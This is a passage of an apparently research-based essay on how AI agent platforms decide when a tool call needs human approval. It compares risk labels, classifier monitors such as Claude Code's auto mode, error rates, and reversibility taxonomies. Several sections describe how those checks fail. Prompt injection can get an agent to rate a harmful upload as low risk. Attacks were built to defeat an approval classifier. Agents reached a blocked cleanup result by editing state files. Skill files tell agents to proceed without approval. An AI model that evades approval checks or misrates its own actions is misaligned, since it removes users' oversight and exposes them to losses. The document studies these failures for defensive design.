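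Listing files and running a project's tests commonly count as safe, while deleting or moving files and installing packages commonly require approval. Cline describes these as "examples, not guarantees".

`security_risk` is a descriptive label, so the developer can change the threshold for an approval prompt without changing what the model does. With `requires_approval`, a directive label, the model decides both how risky a command is and how much risk warrants a prompt. In Cline, for example, deletions and package installations commonly get the same value, so the command settings can't require a prompt for deletions alone.

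### Clicks and keystrokes

An agent that operates a web browser has the same difficulty, because a call to its `click` tool can open a menu or pay for dinner.

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes "action guards", which make the agent ask for permission before actions it judges irreversible, such as closing a tab or clicking a button with side effects. Users who don't trust that judgement can make it ask before every action.

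Google offers a similar check in its Gemini API, where a model can operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The developer's application sends a screenshot and the user's request, and the model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a certain point. The response may also include a `safety_decision`. An internal safety system produces this decision, which has three possible outcomes:

- The action is allowed.
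- `require_confirmation` means that the application must get the user's approval first.
- The action is blocked.

The application carries out the click, so it also has to show the prompt. According to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, if the user refuses or the safety system blocks the action, the application can send the model other feedback or end the session.

According to Google's documentation in May 2026, a response with no `safety_decision` can also mean that the action is allowed. An application can't tell from the missing field whether the safety system approved the action or never checked it. OpenHands avoids this ambiguity by giving unrated actions their own value, and it asks the user to confirm them by default.

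Developers can add restrictions in the model's instructions. For example, The Decoder's report on the earlier Gemini 2.5 version says they can require confirmation before the model controls a medical device. Google also trained a later model to resist prompt injection, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that Google had published no research or attack tests to support its claims about that training.

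### How Claude Code's auto mode rates a call

A rater raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless call, and it misses when it lets a dangerous call through. Neither error rate means much alone, because a rater that flagged every call would never miss a dangerous one.

The most detailed figures concern auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier takes over the decision that the user would otherwise make at an approval prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many calls never reach it:

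1. Tools on a fixed list, such as those that read or search files, run at once, as do calls that match the user's own narrow permission rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reviews the call again, reasoning step by step, only if its first answer is to block. If the call is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

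The second look nearly eliminates false alarms but makes the system miss more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% figure comes from the test closest to real danger, but it represents about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

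In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier recognises that the overwrite is destructive but treats the user's remark as permission. A better risk scale would not fix this, because the error is about what the user agreed to.

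### Error rates on harder cases

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but deliberately didn't specify which targets the agent could touch or how much damage it could risk. The researchers compared auto mode's decisions on 253 resulting actions with the correct decisions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped.

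Part of that figure is due to the second group in Anthropic's scheme. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never received. For example, when a command-line program for cleaning up old files was missing, the agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, with a miss rate of 70.3% and a false alarm rate of 31.9%. This stress test shows that the rating is least reliable when the request is vague, but it can't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, where most requests are easier.

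Anthropic later strengthened the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two more tests. In the first, the company planted one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, far more than the people in the study refused. In the second, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, built attacks to defeat the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% afterwards. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either test.

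| Test of auto mode | Sample | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: staff's ordinary calls | 10,000 | 0.4% | – |
| Anthropic: dangerous actions from real sessions | 52 | – | 17% |
| Anthropic: artificial data leaks | 1,000 | – | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues: vague requests, checked actions only | 160 | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Anthropic: planted commands, after later changes | 1,053 | – | 11% |

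A third test in the same report gives little evidence of how well the classifier works, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. Results for OpenAI's coding agent Codex show more clearly what such a check can add. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the programmer Simon Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of the result.

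False alarms can also be much more common than in Anthropic's ordinary traffic. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Method | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| TAS (the paper's own) | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| Default | 43.3% | 47.5% |
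| Firewalls | 47.2% | 12.7% |
| GuardAgent | 65.1% | 5.0% |
| DRIFT | 69.4% | 15.8% |
| Sentinel | 89.8% | 5.0% |

Even the best method flags more than a third of the harmless cases. Sentinel misses few attacks but flags nine out of ten harmless cases, so a client that used its ratings to decide when to prompt would spare the user very few prompts.

### Commands that hide their effects

Missing information can be a bigger problem for a rater than poor judgement. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command routinely used to remove generated files and rebuild a program. Depending on a project file called a Makefile, it may delete the `build` folder in one project and the source code and its whole history in another. A rater that receives only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

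Cline's list of commands that commonly count as safe has the same problem, because it includes `npm test`, which runs whatever script the project's author assigned to that name.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and the same command, but a harmless tool. A good rater should block the first and allow the second. They gave one model three different kinds of information:

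| Information for the rater | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by the model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A model that rated each call from the conversation alone prevented most of that harm, but only by rating nearly every call as risky. Asking it to predict each call's effects prevented more harm but didn't make it better at distinguishing dangerous calls from safe ones. A trial run did let it distinguish the dangerous tasks from their matching safe versions.

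Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container, an isolated environment with no network connection. It records which files the command changed and which connections it tried to open, and sends the rater a short report. If the rater approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state. For `rm -rf build`, the report would list the deleted files, and for the `scp` upload it would show a failed connection attempt. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the container added about half a second.

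Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the twins. They used auto mode's software with other companies' models in both roles, so the result reflects the design more than the product Anthropic sells.

A trial run works only for effects that the client can undo. Nobody can take back an email or a hotel payment, and a trial without a network connection can't show what a remote service would have done. For those calls, the rater can only read text. A program may also behave differently if it detects the container, and neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who tries this.

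### When the agent rates its own calls

In OpenHands and Cline, the model that proposes a command also rates its risk. If the model has misunderstood the request, it will probably misjudge the risk for the same reason. An agent that mistakes a shared folder for a temporary one proposes to delete it and rates the deletion harmless. Prompt injection makes this worse because the hidden text that causes a model to upload a file can also cause it to rate the upload `LOW`.

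OpenHands acknowledges that its rating model "can be manipulated", and its own example shows how. To trigger a prompt, the example tells the agent to print "hello world" and adds, in capitals, that it should mark this as a high-risk action. This works only if the model obeys the instruction, and a web page that asked for a low rating would rely on the same obedience.

Self-rating still has some use because a model may identify a command as dangerous and run it anyway, the failure named in the title of *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025). If the model's rating reflects the danger, the client can act on it. The tests by Anthropic, Ji and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all used a separate rater, so they don't measure how often a field such as `security_risk` is wrong.

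A separate rater answers the objection more thoroughly, provided that the agent can't argue with it. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier that a deletion is safe, and most hidden instructions never reach it. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier missed more dangerous actions. When it removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer than with the messages alone, but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

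Because of these omissions, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job named `abc123` looked up the name or invented it. The classifier in Anthropic's account is also a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's misconceptions even when it can't read the agent's justifications.

Risk ratings seem to improve when the model sees evidence the agent didn't write. Anthropic's later improvements came mainly from giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and Caper's trial run supplies the same kind of evidence. Giving a second model this evidence is more useful than simply asking it for a second opinion.

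Most people will now encounter automatic ratings through auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's own settings file can't switch it on, which prevents a downloaded project from loosening the checks on itself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

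### Fixed rules that override a rating

The other safeguard against a model misrating its own calls is to check them with code that doesn't follow instructions hidden in text. OpenHands includes analyzers that search each call for known threats, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. A developer can combine them with the model's rating, and OpenHands uses the highest one. If a hidden instruction gets the model to rate `rm -rf` as `LOW` and a rule rates it `HIGH`, the user is still asked to confirm the call. IBM says its coding assistant, Bob, similarly requires manual confirmation for commands with high-risk patterns, even if the user has put the program on an allowed list.

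Under OpenHands' scheme, rules can raise a rating but never lower it, so they don't reduce false alarms. They can, however, accidentally remove a prompt, because OpenHands by default ignores `UNKNOWN` if any other analyzer returns a definite grade. Suppose the model returns `UNKNOWN` because it can't assess a command, and a rule returns `LOW` because it found no familiar pattern. The model's rating alone would have led to a prompt, but the combined rating is `LOW`, so the command runs. A stricter setting, `propagate_unknown`, restores the prompt.

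Pattern matching can also miss risky commands. OpenHands' sample of a custom analyzer checks for six patterns, including `rm -rf`, which it rates `HIGH`, and `curl`, a common download and upload program, which it rates `MEDIUM`. It rates any other command `LOW`, including `rm -r -f build`, which does the same thing as `rm -rf build`, and an upload of the customer list with `scp`. The sample is only meant to show the format, and OpenHands' ready-made rules are more elaborate, but they too can catch only threats that somebody has described.

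*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains why one set of patterns can't handle both approving and refusing commands. To approve a command automatically, the client has to interpret it exactly as the computer will, because `ls; rm -rf build` starts with a harmless listing and then deletes a directory. Refusal requires catching anything that might be dangerous, however oddly it is written. One solution is to use a strict reading for approval and a loose one for refusal, and to prompt the user about commands that are neither approved nor refused. This leads to more prompts for unusual but harmless commands.

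A client can also avoid much of the reading by limiting where commands run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey covering 15 agent systems, describes how Codex runs operations inside a sandbox without asking for approval and prompts the user only when an operation would cross the sandbox's boundary. With the project folder inside the sandbox and the network outside, `ls` and `rm -rf build` would run without a prompt, and the upload would need approval. No model has to rate the three commands, but the sandbox doesn't distinguish between deleting a folder of generated files and deleting the only copy of somebody's work.

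## What the labels should record

Platforms use different properties of an action to decide when to prompt for approval. Dialogflow uses the method type, Codex uses whether a command would leave the sandbox, and OpenHands uses a model's rating of how dangerous the command is. OpenAI gives no criterion for its consequential flag beyond a hotel example, so tool authors have to work out which other actions resemble it. If a scheme relies on the wrong property, even a careful author will produce labels that trigger prompts for the wrong calls.

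### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who sets the label | Possible values | Kind | Depends on inputs? | Can the user make approval persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x-openai-isConsequential` in ChatGPT | Tool author or GPT builder | `true`, `false` | Directive | No | Yes, if `false` |
| The same flag in Copilot, April 2026 | Plugin author | `true`, `false` | Directive | No | Only by allowing the connection |
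| Data-handling labels in Copilot's manifest | Plugin author | Gets public data, gets private data, transforms, exports, changes state | Descriptive | No | Not applicable |
| `x-requireConfirmation` in Bedrock | Agent developer | `ENABLED`, `DISABLED` | Directive | No | Only if the developer builds it |
| Dialogflow's confirmation list | Agent developer | `REQUIRED`, `NOT_REQUIRED`, unspecified | Directive | No | None known |
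| `needsApproval` in OpenAI's Agents SDK | Agent developer | `true`, `false` or a function | Directive | Yes, with a function | For the rest of the run |
| ChatGPT's app permissions | OpenAI grades the action; a user or administrator picks the level | Low-risk or higher-risk; four levels | Grade descriptive, level directive | In some cases | Yes, on eligible personal accounts |
| `security_risk` in OpenHands | The agent's model | `LOW`, `MEDIUM`, `HIGH`, `UNKNOWN` | Descriptive | Yes | None known |
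| `requires_approval` in Cline | The agent's model | `true`, `false` | Directive | Yes | Yes, in the settings |

Most of these labels are directive, so a client can't tell from them whether an operation costs money, deletes something or returns private data. Copilot's data-handling labels are the only ones in the table with separate values for public and private reads.

### Five candidate properties

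Each property below flags some actions that most users would want to approve, but it misses others and also flags some that hardly anyone would mind. The examples are invented.

| Property | Catches | Misses | Flags needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes data | Deleting every reminder | Looking up a colleague's salary in a shared chat channel | Marking an email as read |
| Is hard to undo | Deleting the only copy of a thesis | Booking a $6,000 suite with free cancellation | Emailing yourself a shopping list |
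| Discloses information | Sending a customer list to an outsider | Deleting the only copy of a thesis | Giving a restaurant the name for a reservation |
| Puts a large amount at stake | Paying a $5,000 invoice | Posting an insult under the user's name | Moving $5,000 between the user's own accounts |
| Affects other people | Cancelling a meeting with ten guests | Deleting the user's own tax records | Adding a thumbs-up to a colleague's message |

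Whether an action changes data doesn't determine how serious its consequences are, though it is the easiest property to check in a test account. The salary lookup revealed the figure to everyone in the channel without changing any data. Marking an email as read does change data, but one click reverses it.

Users may want to hear about a harmless change without having to approve it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Planning a two-day schedule averaged only 2.55, yet eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder. A short notice would have been better than an approval prompt in this case.

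How hard an action is to undo often depends on circumstances that a tool's author can't know. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held workshops where 12 experts discussed the effects of actions in phone apps. The experts started with three degrees of reversibility and found them too simple. Some apps let a sender retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return it afterwards, and even a successful cancellation may leave confirmation emails behind.

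In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested several undo procedures and found that they worked only under certain conditions. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor was lost in all three. Restoring a file from a saved copy worked if nobody had edited the file since, but otherwise it erased the later edits. A "reversible" label is therefore incomplete unless it also records how the action can be undone, by whom and until when.

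Reversibility can also be a matter of degree. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each undo step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps its full weight *w*, and a compensating step that loses something gets

*w* × (1 − loss).

In an invented example, if the weight is 1 and cancelling a booking forfeits 30% of its value, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7. An action with an external side effect scores 0. POLAR's gate rejects calls that score below a threshold.

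Disclosure depends on who receives the information and what the agent has read earlier. A call's inputs often identify the recipient, but they don't show what the agent has read. Disclosure can count as a special case of being hard to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, deliberately delivering content to outsiders is irreversible even if the sender can delete the message, because restoring a backup doesn't make a reader forget it.

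The amount at stake also appears only in the inputs, and many harmful actions have no price. Users may care more about other things. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, the task with the highest stakes, checking which file to submit for a grade, got the lowest score for wanting approval, 2.40. Sending an email to a professor, which the researchers had rated a moderate risk, scored 4.65. All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged having told it to do so.

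That result fits both remaining explanations, because the email couldn't be recalled and it reached another person. The researchers say their design can't separate the two. The submission check also left the final step to the student, so the contrast may partly reflect the difference between giving advice and taking action. A study that varied reversibility and visibility separately, with the stakes held constant, could distinguish these explanations.

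In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners considered writing, deletion and system-level permissions risky, but they also weighed the consequences, whether they could recover from them, and whether the action fitted the task they had in mind. A tool's label can't record whether an action fits the task, because that depends on the user's request.

Since every property misses something, a platform can combine several, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT's apps, but a long list flags nearly every action. A shorter rule is to prompt when an action is hard to undo, and to treat disclosure as impossible to undo. This catches four of the five misses in the table. It misses only the refundable suite, which a developer can catch with a per-call rule on the price. A few invented examples are weak support for the rule, but it does let the developer, who knows what counts as a large amount, set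 the threshold.

### What a yes-or-no flag leaves out

Suppose an accounting service has two POST operations, `saveDraft` and `payInvoice`, and its author marks both as consequential. The client receives the same label for a draft that nobody else will see and a payment that the user can't get back. If the labels distinguished the two, the client could save the draft and tell the user afterwards, but ask a manager to approve the payment first. An agent working overnight could finish its drafts and hold the payments until morning.

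*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts what an agent can do into twelve classes. It rates drafts as fully reversible, moving funds as irreversible, and blocking a card or making a trade that the bank can still cancel as partially reversible. It also treats an agent that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval as riskier than a fully autonomous agent that only reads. The safety of a draft depends on how well someone reviews it before it is sent.

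In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) makes the same complaint about security tests that record only whether an attack succeeded. Such tests score an agent that saves an attacker's note in a private file the same as one that gives an outsider lasting access to a sensitive document. Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level scale separates the two cases by whether the action was reversible, whether it reached another party and whether it gave anyone new access.

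A client often has only two choices, to prompt the user or to run the call, and a true/false flag is enough to choose between them if the schema author's threshold for setting it suits every user. But a user who wants prompts for payments and not for drafts can't get that from a flag that is `true` for both.

A schema can include both a description of what a tool does and an instruction about whether using it requires approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes an enterprise schema that gives each tool a mode (`read`, `write` or `commit`), a risk level from low to critical, and a separate true-or-false field for approval. The `commit` mode is for effects that are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own area, such as publishing something to all of a company's stores. Because approval has its own field, a salary lookup could be marked `read` and still require approval.

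### Published taxonomies disagree about email

Researchers have published several scales for agents' actions since 2025. They look alike until one tries to place a common action on them:

| Taxonomy | Levels, mildest first | A sent email |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard* | Safe, low, high | High |
| Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design* | Idempotent, reversible, compensable, irreversible | Compensable |
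| Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do* | Pure, read, write, destructive | Destructive |
| Waghmare and Sufi | No effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, irreversible | Irreversible, if it goes to an outsider |

Zhai and colleagues consider an email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, so they put it in the same class as a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee. Kovalenko and Redchych call an email destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. If a client prompted only before actions in the top class, email would need approval under every one of these four taxonomies except that of Zhai and colleagues. But they designed their classes to work out how an agent can change course in the middle of a task, and a correction may be good enough for that.

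The scales agree better on shopping. Zheng and colleagues rate adding an item to a cart as low risk, and Kovalenko and Redchych classify it as an ordinary write, though they count placing the order as destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych also attach a rule to each effect. The agent should read what it is about to change before a write, and propose the action and wait for confirmation before a destructive call. They record separately whether repeating a call would duplicate its effect. This matters for retries, because resending an email gives the recipient a second copy, while moving a meeting to the same time again is harmless.

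A single standard seems unlikely soon. In January 2025, about 140 experts at a workshop held by the US standards institute NIST proposed seven ways to classify agents' tools, including by function, by access and by risk. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) doesn't choose between them. It notes that classifying by risk depends on where an agent is deployed, and that some participants wanted to combine several approaches. A tool's author doesn't know where it will be deployed, so the author's label is safer if it describes the tool's effect and leaves judging the risk to someone closer to the user.

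### Whether more categories mean less agreement

The main argument for a yes-or-no flag is that people will make fewer mistakes with it. Someone choosing among five levels has more ways to be wrong, and two people labeling similar tools are less likely to choose the same level. Clients may also differ in when they prompt the user, with one starting at "medium" and another at "high".

Tests of agreement between annotators give this argument some support. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two trained annotators labelled actions in phone apps. They agreed on 95.0% of ratings when classing an action's impact as minimal, moderate or significant, but on only 55.5% when choosing between five kinds of reversibility. The first figure may overstate how reliable the simpler scale is. The researchers also labelled samples from two older datasets in which more than nine in ten actions had minimal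 impact, and if the figure includes those samples, many of the choices were easy.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, graded 6,108 tools on five levels of risk. Three AI systems first labelled each tool from its name and description. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.856 for a collection with standardised descriptions but 0.523 for one with vaguer descriptions. A person then labelled 150 tools without seeing the results, matching the final label on 60.0% of them and coming within one level of it on 77.3%.

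The larger disagreements were mainly about access to personal, financial or health data that the descriptions didn't specify clearly. In those cases, the person chose a more cautious level. Both collections used the same five levels, so the number of levels can't explain the gap between 0.523 and 0.856. Better descriptions might improve agreement more than fewer levels would.

Owiredu-Ashley measured an agreement (alpha) of 0.91 between three AI models on a seven-level scale. The models graded records of what an agent had done, including a summary of the inputs, which is easier than predicting what a tool might do. Half of the 188 records contained no harmful effect. The top level is for a chain of increasingly harmful actions, but all three models made the same mistake of grading only the worst single action. High agreement between models therefore doesn't show that their labels are correct.

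Waghmare and Sufi report that a later review matched 50.7% of the ratings in their tool registry, but this doesn't measure independent agreement. The reviewer was one of the two authors, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI system's proposals in batches. The review gave 67 ratings higher than the registry's and six lower. The causes included different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which a clearer definition could settle.

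Disagreement between tool authors over a label also matters only if it changes what the client does. If one author says "hard to recover" and another says "irreversible", a client that prompts for both treats them the same. A developer can later reduce five levels to two, but can't recover the five from a yes-or-no flag. The stronger objection to detailed labels is that authors may not fill them in usefully. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on Model Context Protocol servers. One of the protocol's labels, which separates destructive changes from milder ones, was set on 65.8% of the tools but was relevant to only 12.9%, because it has no meaning for a tool that only reads.

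### Moving a label between platforms

A developer who moves a tool to another platform often has to turn an instruction into a description. Suppose a company's API has three operations with OpenAI's flag, and the new platform has room only for whether an operation changes data:

| Operation | OpenAI's flag | Changes data? | What the move loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /salaries/{name}` | `true` | No | The prompt before a private lookup |
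| `POST /drafts` | `false` | Yes | The author's view that users may skip the prompt |
| `POST /payments` | `true` | Yes | The difference between a payment and a draft |

All three new labels are correct, but the result is still worse. If the new client prompts before every change, it will interrupt users for each draft and look up salaries without asking. To get the prompt back, the developer could label the lookup as changing data. But then a client with a read-only mode would hide the lookup, and anyone checking the label against the tool's behaviour would find it false.

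A "changes data" label also isn't enough to decide whether an operation needs confirmation, so a developer converting it to a confirmation flag must either mark every change `true` or judge each operation again. Changing data and needing confirmation can be confused even within one platform. Dialogflow lets a developer require confirmation for a lookup, but Google Cloud describes the `CONFIRM` value as intended for calls that may write data.

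Waghmare and Sufi measured how much a translation changes on real tools. They converted the Model Context Protocol's labels into their own five classes with a fixed rule:

1. A tool that only reads has no effect.
2. Any other tool that reaches outside systems is irreversible.
3. Of the remaining tools, those marked destructive are hard to recover from and the rest are restorable.

The rule cannot assign an action to the middle class, "compensable", because the protocol has no label for actions that the user can reverse at a known cost. A booking with a cancellation fee therefore has to go in another class.

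Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 got a different class from the protocol's translated labels than from the registry. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the user gets a prompt. The translated labels would drop 20 prompts that the registry requires and add 41 that it doesn't. Ten tools that count as read-only in the protocol's labels are in the registry's most serious class. The registry is a draft made with AI help, so these figures show how much the two schemes differ, not which one is right.

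A developer can avoid most of the loss by keeping the old label, with the reason for it, in the file next to the new one. A note like "Requires confirmation because it returns salaries" remains useful on any platform, since the next developer can look for a setting that protects private data there. If there is no such setting, the developer can require approval in the agent's own code.

### A test that would settle the question

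Researchers can choose between these properties by having several people label the same tools under rival schemes and then comparing the labels with the harm that agents cause. Different people would apply a good label consistently, and it would trigger prompts before harmful calls but few others. None of the studies above does all of this. Waghmare and Sufi planned an experiment with three labellers but completed only the assisted review. They say a proper study would need a fixed definition of which effects count, enough evidence about how each tool works, and ratings collected before the labellers talk to each other.

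They did a version of the second half, counting how often different rules would have led to a prompt in recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and another 1,209 runs contained no attack.

| Rule for prompting | Attack actions that would trigger a prompt (of 29) | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
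| Any action that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, plus a check for data leaving after a read | 29 | 1,904 |

The check in the last row treats a call as irreversible if it could send data out and the agent has already read something, unless the developer has approved the destination. It catches 11 more attacks than the read/write rule, with only nine more prompts. It catches those 11 only because it counts a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reads, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18. This result supports recording disclosure, but it is little evidence on whether labels should be based on whether a call can be reversed rather than whether it changes data.

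The comparison has other limits. The researchers themselves labeled the benchmarks' tools, all the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and attacks on an agent differ from its ordinary mistakes. A replay also can't show whether a user would have refused the call.

A fuller test could borrow a method from Zheng and colleagues, whose annotators labelled 4,939 actions on real websites and could revise a label after seeing what the action did. Labellers could first grade each tool from its schema, as an author or a client would have to. Others could then run the tools in test accounts, try to reverse the effects and record who received what. The schemes whose labels best predicted those results would be worth trying with real users, counting the prompts, finished tasks and losses under each.

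## Whether authors label correctly and users read the prompts

A booking operation may have a label for the right property, such as whether the guest can get a refund, but the label won't protect the guest if its author filled it in wrongly or the guest presses "Allow" without reading the prompt. Both happen, but it is hard to say how often, because most of the figures come from related systems, such as coding agents, and few concern the confirmation flags in tool schemas.

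### Why builders choose `false`

The builder and users of a custom GPT notice every unnecessary confirmation prompt, and users may complain or give up. A missing prompt bothers nobody until a call goes wrong, and then the user usually bears the loss. The builder can let users stop the repeated prompts by setting one field, `x-openai-isConsequential: false`, which gives them an "always allow" button.

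In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls*, a builder complains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time the GPT sends data to an outside service, even with "Always Allow" selected in the GPT's privacy settings. Others call the prompts "super limiting" and say they spoil voice conversations. One poster reports that setting the consequential-action flag to `false` solved the problem, and another confirms that it works on a POST request.

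The builder in *Custom GPTs* wants a way to "confirm forever" an action that sends whatever the user types to an outside address. The reply recommends setting the flag to `false`. Nobody in either thread asks what the receiving service does with the data, although that should decide the flag's value.

Setting `false` on a POST isn't always a mistake. In *How to stop custom GPT displaying Confirm+Deny buttons?*, a builder sets it on an operation that returns the positions of the planets for a given date, time and place. The operation presumably changes nothing, so `false` is a reasonable label. (It didn't help. The builder reports that ChatGPT kept asking even after they had chosen "always allow", and the thread ends without an explanation.)

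Some of the advice in the forum is wrong. Builders write the flag's value into the schema themselves, but a reply in *Always allow button not displayed* claims that they can't set it because "the model determines if it is consequential or not". Another builder passed on ChatGPT's explanation that GET operations need no confirmation, though they get a prompt with an "always allow" button. A builder who believed the reply would never mark a dangerous GET as `true`, thinking they couldn't.

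These threads show that builders have a motive to choose `false`, but not how many of them act on it against their users' interests. Builders who are happy with the default have no reason to post in a forum. Several of the posters seem to be building GPTs for themselves or for a small group, so they would bear the consequences of a bad label.

Some tool authors do have an incentive to label correctly. A hotel that lets an agent book the wrong room has to deal with the refund and the angry guest. Bad labels are therefore most likely where the tool's builder has no connection with the service and doesn't know the users.

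### How often labels are missing or wrong

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often builders override the flag's defaults in GPT action schemas, or a comparison of the flags with what the operations do. Research on GPT actions has addressed other questions. For example, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examines what data the actions collect.

The closest count of how often authors switch off confirmation comes from agent skills, which are reusable instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million English-language skills and estimated that about one in seventeen contained an instruction that reduces human oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without approval. The estimate relies on an automatic detector. In a hand-labelled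 test set, it found 61% of such instructions, and 70% of those it flagged were correct.

Authors ask for more oversight more often than they ask for less. In a hand-labelled sample of passages that mentioned oversight, 36.4% tightened it and 13.3% loosened it. Unlike a schema flag, an instruction in a skill works only if the model follows it. Still, the study shows that authors often switch off questions when a format lets them.

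The best evidence comparing labels with actual effects comes from the Model Context Protocol. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories from the protocol's official registry of tool servers. AI models read the code of 366 tools and classed 269 as destructive, meaning some call to the tool could do lasting damage, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools and mostly agreed, but considered a few of the "destructive" actions harmless or reversible.

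Missing labels were common. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step, with a plausible range of 43% to 88%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 1,626 of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none. This suggests that many authors never consider the labels, since authors who judged each tool separately would sometimes label only some of them.

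Tool authors have little reason to think about risk labels if clients ignore them. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source clients and agent frameworks, and in 39 of them a destructive label did not affect whether the user was prompted. Some server authors skip their own confirmation step because they expect the client to prompt the user, but 32 of the 41 have no approval step by default. When such a server is used with one of these 32 in its default configuration, the user is never prompted.

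Actively wrong labels seem to be rarer. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool with each of the 25 applications among the clients and checked whether a person would have to approve a call. They then calculated what would happen if every application prompted unless a tool's label declared it read-only or non-destructive:

| Result | Current defaults | Prompt unless the label says the tool is safe |
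|---|---|---|
| Destructive pairs that run without approval | 60.7% | 5.4% |
| Harmless pairs that cause a prompt | 32.5% | 82.6% |

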